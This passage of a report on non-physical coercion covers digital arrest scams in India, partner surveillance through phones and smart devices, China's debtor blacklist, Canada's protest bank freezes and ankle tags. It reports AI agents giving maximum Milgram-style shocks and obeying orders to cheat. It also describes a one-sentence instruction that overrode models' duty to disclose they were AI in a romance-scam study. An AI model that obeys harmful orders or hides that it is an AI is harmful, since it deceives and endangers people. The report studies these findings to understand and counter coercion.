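| Suri and colleagues | Wait 12 seconds and lose up to $1.20 | 64% | 64% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give ten apparent shocks | 90% | 90% |
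| Maj and colleagues | Do a tedious task | 63% | 75% |
| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files for 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |
| Haring and colleagues | Keep practising after asking to stop | About 10 minutes | About 22 minutes |

Machines did as well as humans at getting people to obey when the task was short, but worse when it was long and boring. Five studies with different tasks can't establish that as a rule, but it would make sense, because someone who wants to leave after an hour may feel rude walking out on a person but not on a robot.

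### Orders to cheat

*When Humans Obey AI* describes a questionnaire, developed in six studies with 972 participants in total, that measures how far someone treats AI as a legitimate authority and defers to it. In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling game. People who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more.

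This suggests that some people are more susceptible than others, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot's order increased cheating. Some people would cheat in such a game without being told to, and people who defer to an AI might defer just as much to a human. In other experiments, described by Scientific American, researchers told both people and AI models to cheat as much as possible. The models complied, but the people were much more reluctant.

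Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, and his team put AI agents in the place of Milgram's volunteers and had an experimenter tell them to give the shocks. The agents were Google's Gemini, the Chinese model Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT. Ben-Zion says in CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* that the agents went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs, although they afterwards rated the stronger shocks as less moral. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) describes a similar experiment with open-source models.

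These studies bear on whether an operator could find software that would carry out a harmful order, but they don't test whether people obey machines. Even as evidence about software, they have a weakness. Haring and colleagues excluded participants who recognised Milgram's method, but a language model's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of his experiment, so the model may be reproducing the well-known result.

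### Why the laboratory is a poor guide to threats

None of the experiments in which people took orders included a threat. Participants could refuse and lose at most the experimenter's approval, so these studies measure obedience without coercion. A real threat might make people obey more, but it also gives them a reason to ask whether the person making it is genuine.

Participants also have good reason to trust researchers. They have signed a consent form, a university is responsible for their safety, and they can assume the people in charge would not let anyone come to serious harm. Someone who renames files for 80 minutes because a researcher asks may think the data will be useful, and might still hang up on a stranger who phones and demands their savings.

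No ethics committee would allow researchers to frighten people for weeks, cut them off from their families and take their money, so experiments will miss any increase in obedience that these methods cause. Evidence about them has to come from real crimes, where the stakes are real but victims are not randomly assigned.

### Three months under "digital arrest"

In India, criminals posing as police officers, prosecutors and judges phone people, tell them they are suspects in a serious case, and keep them on video calls while demanding money. Indians call this "digital arrest".

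According to the Free Press Journal, a senior doctor in Gandhinagar, Gujarat, lived like this for more than three months, from 15 March to 25 June. The impostors played a telecom official, a police officer, public prosecutors and a notary. They convinced her that she was under investigation with forged documents from the Enforcement Directorate, the agency that investigates money laundering. She had to stay in constant video contact and share her phone's location, even when she travelled. They told her to "park" assets worth about ₹20 crore (200 million rupees) while the inquiry continued. She cashed in deposits, took out loans, sold gold and shares, and sent ₹19.24 crore, roughly $2 million, to about 30 accounts.

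An 81-year-old businessman in Belagavi, in southern India, lost ₹15.45 crore in about six weeks in February and March 2026. One caller claimed to be from the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal investigation agency, and accused him of links to a well-known airline founder. Another, posing as a central bank official, got him to cash in his deposits and shares. He stayed alone in his room for days and kept sending money. The fraud was discovered only when his son visited for a festival.

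Both victims could have walked out of the house. The doctor did travel, and she took her supposed custody with her on her phone.

### How the confinement works

Fake court orders and impostor judges make the threat believable. According to the prosecution's account in the Delhi High Court's *Oma Kant Gupta versus State of NCT of Delhi* (2026), callers sent a woman what looked like a Supreme Court order, and someone posing as a judge told her on a group video call that there was a warrant for her arrest. The industrialist S. P. Oswal, aged 82, sat through what looked like a Supreme Court hearing with an impostor playing the chief justice, and sent nearly ₹7 crore, according to NDTV's *India Lost Rs 54,000 Crore To 'Digital Arrest' Scams. What Must Change*. Most people have never received a real warrant, so they have nothing to compare a forged one with.

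Two experts in *The Digital Arrest Scam That Made India's Supreme Court Take Note* (Jain, 2025) disagree about why the uniforms and seals work so well. The psychologist Nirali Bhatia thinks law-abiding people panic when an official accuses them because they are anxious to stay out of trouble. Srinivas Kodali, a journalist who writes about cybersecurity, says many Indians expect the police to be corrupt, so an officer who demands money on a screen seems normal. Bhatia's explanation fits the Gandhinagar doctor better, since the callers told her to move her assets for an investigation and did not ask for a bribe. Kodali's might explain victims who paid to make a case go away.

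Constant video lets the callers see whether the target is obeying. It also makes their other claims more credible, because a target who can be seen in his own kitchen may believe the callers can do other things too. Jain interviewed Harish Sachdeva, a retired government employee from Ambala. The callers kept him and his wife on Skype in September 2025, and the couple had to ask permission to use the bathroom. The callers timed Sachdeva when he went to a neighbour's house for a prayer service, and knew when he had gone out to buy milk.

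The same video connection lets callers keep the target isolated, which keeps the threat credible. A frightened person would normally phone a relative or a lawyer, and almost any of them would say that the police do not work this way. The Delhi callers told the woman not to speak to anyone or leave her house without permission.

Finally, the callers demand the money in stages. One professor lost ₹7.67 crore in 42 payments over three months. Each payment makes the next one harder to refuse, because stopping means admitting that the earlier money is lost.

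The promise that the money is only "parked" or awaiting verification also makes the demand seem cheaper than it is. If a target is 95% sure that she will get her money back, sending ₹10 million feels like an expected loss of only ₹500,000, which may seem a fair price for avoiding prison. A blackmailer cannot make his demand seem cheaper this way, because his victims know they will not get the money back. The promise of repayment helps explain why people handed over nearly everything they owned and then borrowed more.

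### How much money is involved?

The government told the Supreme Court in a submission that losses from digital arrest totaled about ₹3,000 crore (roughly $300 million), the Free Press Journal reports. The ₹54,000 crore that an NDTV headline attributes to these scams covers digital fraud in general between April 2021 and November 2025.

The smaller figure may still be too low. Shweta Arya, a woman in Gurgaon who lost her life savings after eight days on Skype, needed 20 days to get a case on record because police at first refused to register her complaint. None of these figures includes calls that people hung up on. The Indian cases show that one person can lose an enormous sum to this form of coercion, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

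### Does a bluff coerce?

The callers could not arrest anybody. If the doctor had switched off her phone on the first day, the worst she could have expected was more calls. But she believed the threat, so they coerced her by Nozick's conditions. They also coerced her under the definition used here, because she had done nothing wrong and was entitled to be left alone, and they made her believe that she would not be if she refused.

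Deception also accounts for much of the compliance, and it is hard to separate from coercion. The false promise of a refund is ordinary fraud, but the threat of arrest explains why she could not take a day to think about it.

As Anderson would expect, the bluff relies on real police and prisons. The doctor feared force, though none backed the demand. Digital arrest therefore shows that people will give up a great deal without any use of physical force if they expect force later. It is weaker evidence that a threat would work on people who know no force will follow.

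Anderson also expected bluffs to lose their effect when too many people use them. That may have begun in India, where reported fraud has fallen, though the Supreme Court has warned that this is no reason to relax. Arrests, better banking controls or unreported cases could also explain the fall. If people learn to hang up, genuine officers will find it harder to reach witnesses by phone.

### How much of it is automated?

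People did most of the work in these cases. Several had to play roles and keep up a conversation for weeks, while software provided the video link, the location tracking and probably the forged documents. In Arya's case, the callers also cloned her phone, which let them read the passcodes her bank sent and approve large transactions when the bank's automated system called to check them.

Such labour is profitable when the victim is rich. The doctor lost about ₹1.9 million for each day of her confinement, enough to pay many callers. Spending three months on someone with savings of ₹50,000 isn't profitable for human callers, but it might be if software did the watching and talking.

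Language models already have some of the necessary abilities. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment in which participants exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was a language model. Both partners followed a trust-building plan that the researchers based on romance scammers' methods. The models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, had safeguards meant to make them disclose that they were AI, but a one-sentence instruction overrode these. The experiment covered friendly text messages, which are a long way from convincingly impersonating a police officer on live video. Newer models would presumably be better at both.

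An automated caller would probably have to pass as human. The longer obedience experiments found a gap between robots and people, and Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes a series of studies in which humanlike AI agents influenced people less than plainly robotic ones. In a simulated self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind. But people presumably knew these agents were machines. A fraudster would present the machine as a police officer, so these results offer little reassurance.

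### What breaks the spell

In several of these cases the fraud ended when someone else reached the victim. A friend got Arya on the phone and told her how to disconnect, and the Belagavi businessman's son came in person. The Ambala couple freed themselves with their daughter's help, but they believe the callers messaged her once there was no more money to take. A relative who arrives at that stage ends the confinement but saves no money. Relatives could help more if they knew beforehand that a parent who suddenly stops answering the phone may need a visit.

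Warnings to the public have had limited success. Prime Minister Narendra Modi talked about digital arrest on his radio programme in October 2024, and banks regularly send messages about it, yet the Belagavi case began 16 months after the broadcast. Arya suspected a scam from the start but stayed on the line out of curiosity. A simpler official message might do better. Mimansa Ambastha, a lawyer who has represented victims, wants the government to state formally that no Indian agency may conduct custodial interrogations by video call. She also wants every summons to carry a code that people can check against a government database. The code would make forged documents easier to detect, but only if the target was free to check it.

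Banks see the money leave, so they may be better placed than relatives to step in early. The chief justice asked why their systems had raised no alarm when a pensioner who usually withdrew ₹20,000 suddenly moved ₹5 million or more. Bank staff can break the isolation that the callers depend on by asking the customer a few questions in private. An automated call to the customer's phone is much less useful because the phone may be cloned, as Arya's was, and a customer whom the callers are watching may lie to protect herself.

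Delaying payments works like Schelling's time lock on a bank vault. In the Delhi case, the woman sent ₹3 million on 18 March 2025. The money moved from the receiving account to others the same day, leaving ₹6,722, and she reported the fraud five days later. A 24-hour delay would not have saved her money unless someone had also spoken to her during it. A week's delay on large transfers to new recipients might have, but it would also hold up honest people buying a house or paying for an operation. Alerting a relative the customer has chosen in advance would cause less disruption, although relatives are sometimes the ones taking the money.

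The Supreme Court took up the problem on its own initiative on 17 October 2025, after the Ambala couple wrote to it. It said that forging judges' orders was too serious to treat as ordinary cheating or cybercrime. The Delhi High Court later quoted this passage. In December the Supreme Court gave the CBI full freedom to investigate the scams, including bankers who helped them and the "mule" accounts used to move the money. It later told the central bank to write a standard procedure for freezing mule accounts and delaying suspicious payments. On 4 August 2026 the court ordered the government, the states, the central bank and the telecom authorities to prepare a common procedure against digital arrest. It also asked for ways to return victims' money within a fixed time.

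Recovery has been slow. A scheme that covers 57 banks has returned about ₹18 crore in 36,290 cases, or roughly ₹5,000 a case. The total is less than the Gandhinagar doctor alone lost. The court's orders will therefore help mainly by stopping payments before they leave victims' accounts.

The CBI has concentrated on the bank accounts. In its latest operation it searched 89 places in 20 states and arrested three people it accuses of receiving or moving the money. Many of the callers work from Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where Ambastha says legal cooperation is slow, but they still need someone to open a bank account in India.

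## How are phones and household devices used to control a partner?

A man who wants to control his wife already sees much of what she does at home, and he can use her phone to monitor most of the rest. In a digital arrest scam, the callers have to keep a stranger on video to see whether she obeys.

The American sociologist Evan Stark (1942–2024) developed the concept of coercive control, a lasting pattern of monitoring, isolation and threats that one person uses to dominate another, usually a partner. He thought it resembled kidnapping or slavery more than the separate assaults people usually picture as domestic violence. A woman in this position may follow her partner's rules about where she can go and whom she can see for years without being physically injured. Men suffer it too, but in German police figures for 2025, about 80% of the people affected by partner violence were women and 77%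 of the suspects were men.

### Why the controller has to watch

A husband who forbids his wife to see a friend can punish only the visits he finds out about. Suppose he discovers and punishes one visit in ten (p = 0.10), and there is a one-in-twenty chance that he punishes her when she has stayed at home (q = 0.05). The gap between p and q in the compliance formula is then 0.05. If her phone shows him where she is and he discovers and punishes nine visits in ten, the gap grows to 0.85, which is 17 times as large. A punishment one-seventeenth as severe would then keep her at home just as well, so he may be able to control her by shouting at her for an evening instead of hitting her.

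A practice guide for mental health professionals, *Identifying, assessing and responding to perpetration of domestic abuse*, treats checking on a partner's whereabouts as a key tactic that makes continued control possible.

A controller with better information can still be unfair, though. Alison, a survivor quoted in *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, said she was "constantly made to feel like I was lying". Her partner tracked her phone but kept questioning her about where she was. The formula suggests she had little reason to obey a man who accused her anyway, but it covers only a single demand. Refusing all of a partner's demands usually means leaving him, which can put a woman in danger and cause her to lose her home.

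### What each technology adds

| Technology | What the partner can see | What the partner can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Phone contract or online account that he owns or shares | Whom she contacts, and sometimes her messages and photos | Her phone service or the account |
| Location sharing and tracking tags | Where she is | Nothing directly |
| Stalkerware (software that secretly passes on a phone's activity) | Messages, app use and location | Usually nothing |
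| Cameras in the home | Who visits and what she does there | Nothing directly |
| Smart locks and thermostats | Sometimes when she comes and goes | Heat, or the use of a door |
| Banking apps and digital wallets | What she spends | Her money |

Most of these technologies let one partner monitor the other, while the penalty comes from somewhere else. Nicola, a British woman whose story Holly Evans tells in *‘My ex-partner put spyware on my phone to track my every move’*, took a train she had booked at the last minute and found her ex-partner sitting outside the station. A repair shop later took an hour to find a monitoring program on her phone. Her ex-partner does not seem to have demanded anything, so this was stalking rather than coercion as defined here, but the same program could have helped enforce a demand.

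Smart locks are different because abusers can use them to apply force. Emma Pickering, who runs the technology abuse team at the British charity Refuge, said in The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns* (2026) that abusers can use them from another country to trap someone inside a property or shut them out. Locking a woman in is force under Anderson's definition, however far away the man is, because it constrains her body by physical means.

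A partner can exert control through digital financial products, without any special device. Ipsos surveyed more than 1,990 women and girls aged 16 to 24 across the UK, and 19% said that a current or former partner had abused them economically through such a product in the past 12 months. Partners had withheld log-in details from 12%, according to LBC's *Digital financial products used as ‘weapons of abuse’ against women and girls*. Of those who had experienced economic abuse, 36% (about 7% of everyone surveyed) said it had prevented them from leaving.

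### What survivors and support workers describe

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed account of how abusers work. It draws on 11 focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who help survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's phone. Twenty-seven described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. Participants also gave 47 reports of tracking through location services, including tools for finding a lost phone.

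Fifteen participants suspected spyware, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases. Freed and colleagues concluded that most abusers needed no advanced skills, and coined the term "UI-bound adversary" for someone who gets into a device or account with the right password and then uses only its ordinary menus. Security systems are mostly designed to keep out strangers who lack the password, so they offer little protection against a partner who has it.

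These numbers are not rates, because one social worker may be reporting on a hundred clients, and a survivor in a focus group may mention only what the others have just brought up. All the survivors were women, and all but one said they no longer lived with the abuser.

In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied five online forums where people discussed how to spy on a partner. They, too, argued that the physical access and trust within a relationship make the problem hard to address.

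Work on household devices is newer and rests on smaller samples. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on 20 interviews about abuse through devices such as thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers. *Smart Homes, Smart Harms* (Knittel, 2023) combines interviews in Michigan with a study of a Reddit forum. One interviewee, Maggie, noticed that her ex-boyfriend called whenever she took their baby out. If she went to the clinic, he asked whether the child was ill. Her new boyfriend eventually found a camera behind the television. The ex had hidden wireless cameras in the house while visiting his son and could watch the footage from his phone.

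Maggie found and disabled the cameras, hired an expert to check the house and got a new phone. She still worried that it could happen again.

### Smart homes in the news, phones in the casework

A 2026 German survey gives the most direct comparison with Maggie's case. It asked 175 workers in women's shelters and advice centres about their consultations, 51% of which had touched on digital abuse. According to *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*, a German news report on the survey, 90% of the digital cases involved direct access to the victim's devices or accounts. In about a quarter, the abuser had linked the victim's messaging account to his own computer. Only 3.2% involved smart-home devices.

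That is a pilot study, and support workers can count only the abuse that clients mention or that they think to ask about. Smart-home abuse may be especially easy to miss because abusers hide the devices. Knittel also found that survivors of this kind of abuse avoided formal services and turned to friends and relatives who knew about technology. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the ranking. A 2026 review, *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence against women and girls in sub-Saharan Africa*, also describes control mainly through WhatsApp, forced password disclosure and GPS tracking.

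Press coverage has concentrated on newer gadgets. The Independent's article on watches and rings followed figures from Refuge, whose specialist team received 829 referrals in 2025, up from 512 in 2024. The article says most reports to the charity involve wearable health technology, but it gives no breakdown and may mean only reports about smart devices. Mina, the survivor it features, learned that her abuser was following her through cloud accounts linked to her smartwatch. A journalist could call that a smartwatch case, while a German support worker might have counted it as account access.

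In its more recent count, Refuge recorded 967 referrals from April 2025 to March 2026, up from 542 the year before. Refuge notes that the team handles economic abuse as well as technology-enabled abuse. The number of survivors reporting economic abuse rose from 198 to 414, which accounts for about half of the increase. Kiera Brodie, who trains staff for the same team, cites the overall rise in *Lessons from the Frontline* as evidence that smart-home abuse is "not a marginal trend". She may be right, but the total can't establish that because it also includes cases involving debts and stolen passwords. Referrals also rise when more people hear about a service.

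Police recorded 431 coercive control cases involving GPS trackers or AirTags, Apple's coin-sized tags for finding lost things, in 2024, up from 38 in 2018, according to The Independent's *How stalkers are weaponising Airtags and GPS trackers to harass their victims*. Only 18 of 44 forces supplied figures, so the real number is probably higher. Part of the rise must reflect the arrival of AirTags, which are cheap and went on sale only in 2021, and officers may also have become better at recording the use of trackers.

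Estimates of the whole problem vary as widely. In Austria, FH Campus Wien's *(K)ein Raum* reported that 13.3% of consultations concerned online violence in relationships, a quarter of the German figure. The German survey counted any consultation in which digital abuse came up, which may explain some of the difference. The Austrian researchers also suspected that some advice centres still fail to recognise digital abuse. Experts have not agreed on a common measure. Koukopoulos, Janickyj and Tanczer (2025), in *Defining and Conceptualizing Technology-Facilitated Abuse (“Tech Abuse”)*, consulted 316 specialists and found that few knew the existing measurement tools well.

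### How much is the technology and how much the relationship?

A partner often already has the secrets and account access that a stranger would have to obtain to blackmail someone. In Freed and colleagues' study, 28 participants described victims who had shared their passwords while the relationship was good, to show that their partners could trust them. Other victims had partners who knew their history well enough to guess the answers to their security questions.

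Many people also consider this access normal. eSafety Commissioner's *Track, harass, repeat*, which reports a survey of 2,046 people, found that almost a quarter of Australian adults think it reasonable to expect a partner's device codes, and 13.6% think it reasonable to expect to track a partner whenever they want. The second figure is 18.6% for those aged 18 to 24, according to eSafety Commissioner's *Youth support for tracking apps raises red flag for coercive control*. Most people who hold these attitudes presumably never abuse anyone, but the attitudes make it harder for a woman to refuse to share her password without seeming to hide something.

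Abusers often back their demands with their own, illegal force as well. Some of the abusers in New York got passwords by threatening to throw the victim out of the house, and others by hurting her. One tracked a woman to the building where she was getting help and kicked in the front door. When such a man texts "Why are you at your sister's?", he isn't touching her, but she knows what he may do when she gets home.

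We can't attribute all of a woman's obedience to the phone, because no study here compares similar couples with and without the technology, and men controlled their wives long before smartphones existed. The best argument that technology plays a large part is what happens after a woman leaves. Freed and colleagues found that digital harassment often began or grew worse once the abuser had lost physical access. Maggie's ex no longer lived with her, and without the cameras he would have had to wait outside the house.

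Fear of technology also helps abusers control their partners. Some survivors in New York felt that the abuser had "magical" powers because he always knew where they were. A woman who believes that he can read everything will behave as if he can, even if he learned her plans from a mutual friend's Facebook page. Bluffing about how much he can see may discourage her from using her phone to ask for help.

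### Laws against a pattern

Many of the individual acts look minor. Opening a shared account and checking a map may break no rule, and asking a partner once where they have been is ordinary conversation. *From housing to home and belonging* notes that the UK has responded by making coercive control a separate criminal offence. Connecticut has expanded its legal definition of domestic violence to include coercive control.

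An offence helps only if the police recognise the pattern. Mina's abuser tracked her through the watch, which she had left behind when she fled, and the police told her that no crime had been committed, according to The News International's *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns*. Nicola says she made 35 reports. Court orders against contact also have limits. Support workers in New York described abusers who switched to untraceable numbers, or to fake profiles that the survivor recognised but couldn't prove were his. Unlike an anonymous extortionist, an abusive partner has a name and address that the victim knows, but he is protected because it is hard to prove that he, and not she, was using the account.

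### When cutting off access is dangerous

The obvious remedy is to separate the partners' accounts. Professionals in New York said one of the first things they advised was getting a new phone that the abuser did not own. Refuge publishes guides to securing accounts and household devices, and Apple has added a Safety Check feature to its phones. Berlin, Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein have technical advice centres that support shelter staff, who cannot be expected to know every device.

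Some women depend on their partner for a phone. One case worker described a client whose partner paid for her phone and would cut it off if she disobeyed. It was the only number her sick grandmother had for her. Freed and colleagues also heard of at least ten cases in which abusers had given devices to children they shared with the victim. One social worker said that an abuser may use a child's phone to find out what is going on in the mother's home. The mother may not be allowed to take the phone away, because the father may have a legal right to contact his child.

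Separating accounts can also provoke violence. Freed and colleagues warn that uninstalling spyware may trigger a more severe attack by cutting off the abuser's access. When the signal disappears, he learns that she has found the spyware and may be about to leave. Connecticut named its law partly after Jennifer Magnano, whose estranged husband shot her in 2007. Her case is not known to have involved spyware, but it shows why advisers take separation so seriously. None of these studies measured how often cutting off digital access leads to an assault, so the warning rests on the experience of survivors and the people who help them.

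A woman whose partner monitors her phone can keep using it as usual and contact a lawyer or a shelter on a second phone, so that he continues to see ordinary traffic on the first. Ashton Wood, who runs the Australian charity DV Safe Phone, says in AAP's *Dark side of young people's phone habit revealed* that someone in danger needs a device the partner does not know about. However, the woman remains under surveillance until she is ready to leave, and her partner may find the second phone.

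Freed and colleagues also want companies to review new features from an abuser's point of view before releasing them. For example, an app that shows recent locations on its opening screen would be useful to a jealous partner and of little interest to most other people. Removing that display would take almost no effort. Regular reminders that location sharing is on would help the many survivors who did not know that anyone could follow them, but not a woman whose partner has ordered her to leave it on.

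## What can a state compel through identity, payment and tracking systems?

A government already holds the registers that connect a name with an identity card, a number plate, a bank account and a phone number, whereas a jealous partner has to get into a woman's phone before he can follow her movements. It can also order companies to act on those registers, and it can send the police. This makes the effect of its automated penalties harder to judge than that of a lender's lock, because someone who obeys a text message from the police may be reacting to the message or to the possibility that officers will follow.

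### Debtors who can't buy a plane ticket

China does not give every citizen a single national score that falls when they misbehave, though many people outside the country believe it does. Its social credit system is a patchwork of lists and records based on many different regulations, laws and court interpretations, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, a guide by the consultancy ChoZan. The part that most clearly makes people act is a list of those who defy court judgments, which does not score them.

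The Supreme People's Court, China's top court, put its list of judgment defaulters online in 2013. According to the guide, a court adds people only after a judgment against them has taken effect and they have refused to obey it despite having the means. The court notifies them in writing, and they can apply to come off the list once they have paid. Until then, anyone can look up their name and part of their identity card number. The top court uses this exposure to compel compliance, Cao reports in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (2026). It has also arranged with banks and transport authorities to stop defaulters from buying airline tickets, high-speed rail tickets and luxury goods.

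China can enforce its travel ban on court-listed debtors without finding them, because airlines and railway companies identify buyers by identity card or passport and refuse to sell to anyone on the list. By July 2019 courts had listed more than 14.5 million people, and the ban had blocked the sale of about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). China Services Info's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt* reports that 60 government bodies had agreed to impose dozens of other restrictions, and that the top court had shared its data with more than 3,900 banks and other financial institutions.

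The ticket figures are poor evidence that the list works, because each refusal records somebody who was still on it, and a debtor who tries to fly every month adds twelve to the total in a year. The number of people who complied with court orders is a better measure. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) reports the top court's count of 10.59 million people and companies listed by mid-2018 and 2.46 million individuals who had complied, a little under a quarter. Only 580,000 had complied by the end of 2016. China Services Info's *Top court turns up heat on verdict compliance* notes that the court started working with other authorities to restrict defaulters' daily lives in 2016, so the rise followed the bans. Losing access to flights and fast trains may have led some people to comply when being publicly listed had not.

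But the court published no comparison with similar debtors it left off the list. Some of the 2.46 million would have paid anyway, or paid because they expected the court to seize their property. The list was also growing quickly, and the court has an interest in showing that people obey its judgments.

The ban bars someone who owes 5,000 yuan from the same flights as someone who owes 5 million. Under the compliance formula, it should therefore work best on small debts owed by people who travel a lot. A debtor who owes a large sum may prefer to keep the money and travel by hard seat on slow trains, which the ban still allows.

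Courts can also hold debtors criminally accountable for defying verdicts, and did so with 4,461 people in 2025, according to Cao's *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* (2026). By comparison, courts added 2.457 million entries to the list in 2024, so for nearly everyone on it the penalties are limited to exposure and lost services. The top court doesn't think those penalties are enough. It stressed that seizing a debtor's main assets remains essential, and it is working with more than ten agencies against debtors who use virtual or cross-border assets to evade judgments.

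In China, people who cannot pay go on a separate list, which bars them from travelling first class, staying in high-end hotels, or buying property and luxury vehicles, according to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025). This stops them from spending money they owe to others on these purchases, but it cannot make them pay. China also has no nationwide personal bankruptcy system through which they could clear the debt. Shenzhen began hearing personal bankruptcy cases in 2021 and had settled 350 by the end of 2024.

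Courts added 23.4% fewer entries to the list in 2024 than the year before, the first drop since the list began, and 2.821 million entries came off after people repaired their credit, according to a summary of court figures by Zhitong Finance (2025). GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025) reports that new listings fell another 2.46% in the first half of 2025, although new enforcement cases rose by 13.62%. Debtors may be paying sooner to stay off the list, but courts may also be listing people more sparingly, in which case the fall would be weak evidence of obedience.

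It is debatable whether the Chinese debtor list is coercive under the definition used here. A court has already ruled against the debtor, and the state demands only the sum due, much like an electricity company warning a customer about an unpaid bill. Publishing the debtor's name is harder to defend on those grounds. A lending app that messages a borrower's employer uses the same pressure, and the main difference is that a judge has first ruled on the Chinese debt.

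### Freezing protesters' bank accounts

Canada's government cut people off from their money without a judge's approval. In January and February 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions and Justin Trudeau's government blocked streets around Parliament in Ottawa for about three weeks, many of them with large trucks. Trucks also blocked important border crossings to the United States. On 14 February, the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since it became law in 1988. The act allowed the government to prohibit public assemblies, forbid people to support the protest and direct banks to freeze assets, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026).

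The freezes used very little new technology. Police gave financial institutions the names of people connected to vehicles in the protest zone, and the institutions had to freeze their accounts and report on their finances. An ordinary bank can do this quickly because it already has records identifying its customers and can block every card and transfer at once. Losing all access to bank accounts also puts much more pressure on a person than losing a plane ticket, since they may be unable to buy food or pay rent.

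Evan Blackman, a protester from the Ottawa area, found out about the freeze on his bank accounts too late for it to influence him. Police arrested him on 18 February during the operation that cleared the city centre. Hours after they released him, he discovered that he could not access the money in any of his accounts, according to *Ottawa man appeals after bank accounts frozen under Emergencies Act* in the Western Standard, a conservative news site.

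Other protesters may have driven home after hearing that banks were freezing accounts. It is hard to tell how many did, because the government announced the financial measures only four days before the police moved in. The freezes alone did not clear the streets of Ottawa, and the government still needed police to do it. Blackman's lawyers argue that the freezes and the police operation formed one coordinated effort to end the protest. The judge who convicted him of mischief and obstruction in November 2025 disagreed and treated the freeze as separate from the arrest. Blackman has appealed.

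In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify using the act. He also faulted the government for not requiring an objective standard before banks froze accounts, meadowlakeNOW reports. The national police force, the RCMP, needed only a "bare belief" about a person, according to Canadian Lawyer. Mosley accepted that clearing the blockades was an important aim, but the measures applied nationwide and the government had less intrusive options.

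The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld that decision on 16 January 2026. It found that the government had exceeded its legal powers and infringed the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches. The problem with the financial searches was mostly procedural, because no neutral person had to approve them in advance and nobody had to tell account holders that their information was going to the police or the intelligence service. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026), the judges said the order "effectively deputized" the banks to act for the police.

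The government argues that its measures were targeted, proportional and short-lived, and that the courts judged with hindsight a decision ministers had to make during a crisis. The argument about duration has some merit, since a freeze of a few days does much less harm than an indefinite one. But it does not answer the complaint about targeting, because a bank acting on a police list cannot know whether a customer blocked a border crossing or stood on the pavement with a placard. Threatening the savings of someone who blocked a crossing resembles ordinary law enforcement, but doing the same to a peaceful protester is coercion, because people are entitled to protest peacefully without losing access to their money.

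On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, as Droit-inc's *La Cour suprême se penchera sur la Loi sur les mesures d'urgence* (2026) reports. Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal* points out that the decision to hear the appeal overturns neither ruling. The case may restrain a future government, but it did nothing for people like Blackman at the time, because a person with a frozen account needs the money within days and the first judgment against the freezes came nearly two years later.

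### Tags on the ankle

Courts and other authorities also use electronic monitoring, usually a GPS device locked around the ankle, to control where people go. The wearer may live at home but has to stay within set areas and keep to set hours. The device touches the body, so this is not strictly coercion without contact, but it does not physically stop the wearer from leaving. If the wearer breaks the rules, the system reports the breach and the wearer risks detention.

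Pau Pérez-Sales describes tagging as an extension of custody into the community. It meets most of the six conditions. The authority can see almost continuously whether the wearer obeys, it can threaten to take away the wearer's remaining liberty, and the threat is credible because the police will enforce it. Tagging is also coercion backed by force, since the tag would not compel the wearer if nobody could arrest them.

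Tracking is weakest at confirming that an alert is a real breach, because a flat battery or a lost signal can look much like an escape. Suppose that in one week 25 out of 500 wearers break their curfew and another 100 have batteries run out. An officer who treats every alert as a breach will be wrong four times out of five. Fear of a false alarm affects wearers' daily lives even when they follow every rule. OpenGlobalRights' *Carceral technology and the normalization of psychological torture* describes people who worry constantly about batteries and connections, sleep near a power socket, and have to schedule shopping and medical appointments in advance. One wearer could go out for only four hours on three days a week, which was too little for a job and a university internship, and gave up buying things such as soap and clothing.

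The essay uses individual experiences to argue that tagging can amount to psychological torture, a threshold discussed in this report's first section. It does not measure how common these experiences are or whether tagged people obey. How coercive a tag is also depends on what it replaces. It gives back most of an ordinary life to someone who would otherwise be in a cell, but only adds a threat for someone a judge would otherwise have released without conditions.

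Any claim that electronic tags reduce crime depends on whom tagged people are compared with. If judges mainly tag people they already consider safe, tagged people will reoffend less than prisoners even if the device does nothing. A fair test compares similar people who were tagged, imprisoned or sent home because of chance or the habits of different judges. Even then, a study might find less reoffending after tagging than after prison because prison makes people more likely to reoffend. That would be weak evidence that the threat of being sent back to prison deters people wearing tags.

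### A million texts about headscarves

A court orders a tag for a particular person whose case it has heard, whereas Iran's police watch everyone who drives past a camera. Iranian law requires women to cover their hair and wear loose clothing. For years the "morality police" enforced this in the street. On 13 September 2022 they arrested Jina Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old, outside a Tehran metro station. She collapsed 26 minutes after reaching a detention centre and died three days later. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2024) concluded that physical violence had led to her death. Mass protests followed, and the mission's investigators considered it credible that 551 people had died in them by September 2023.

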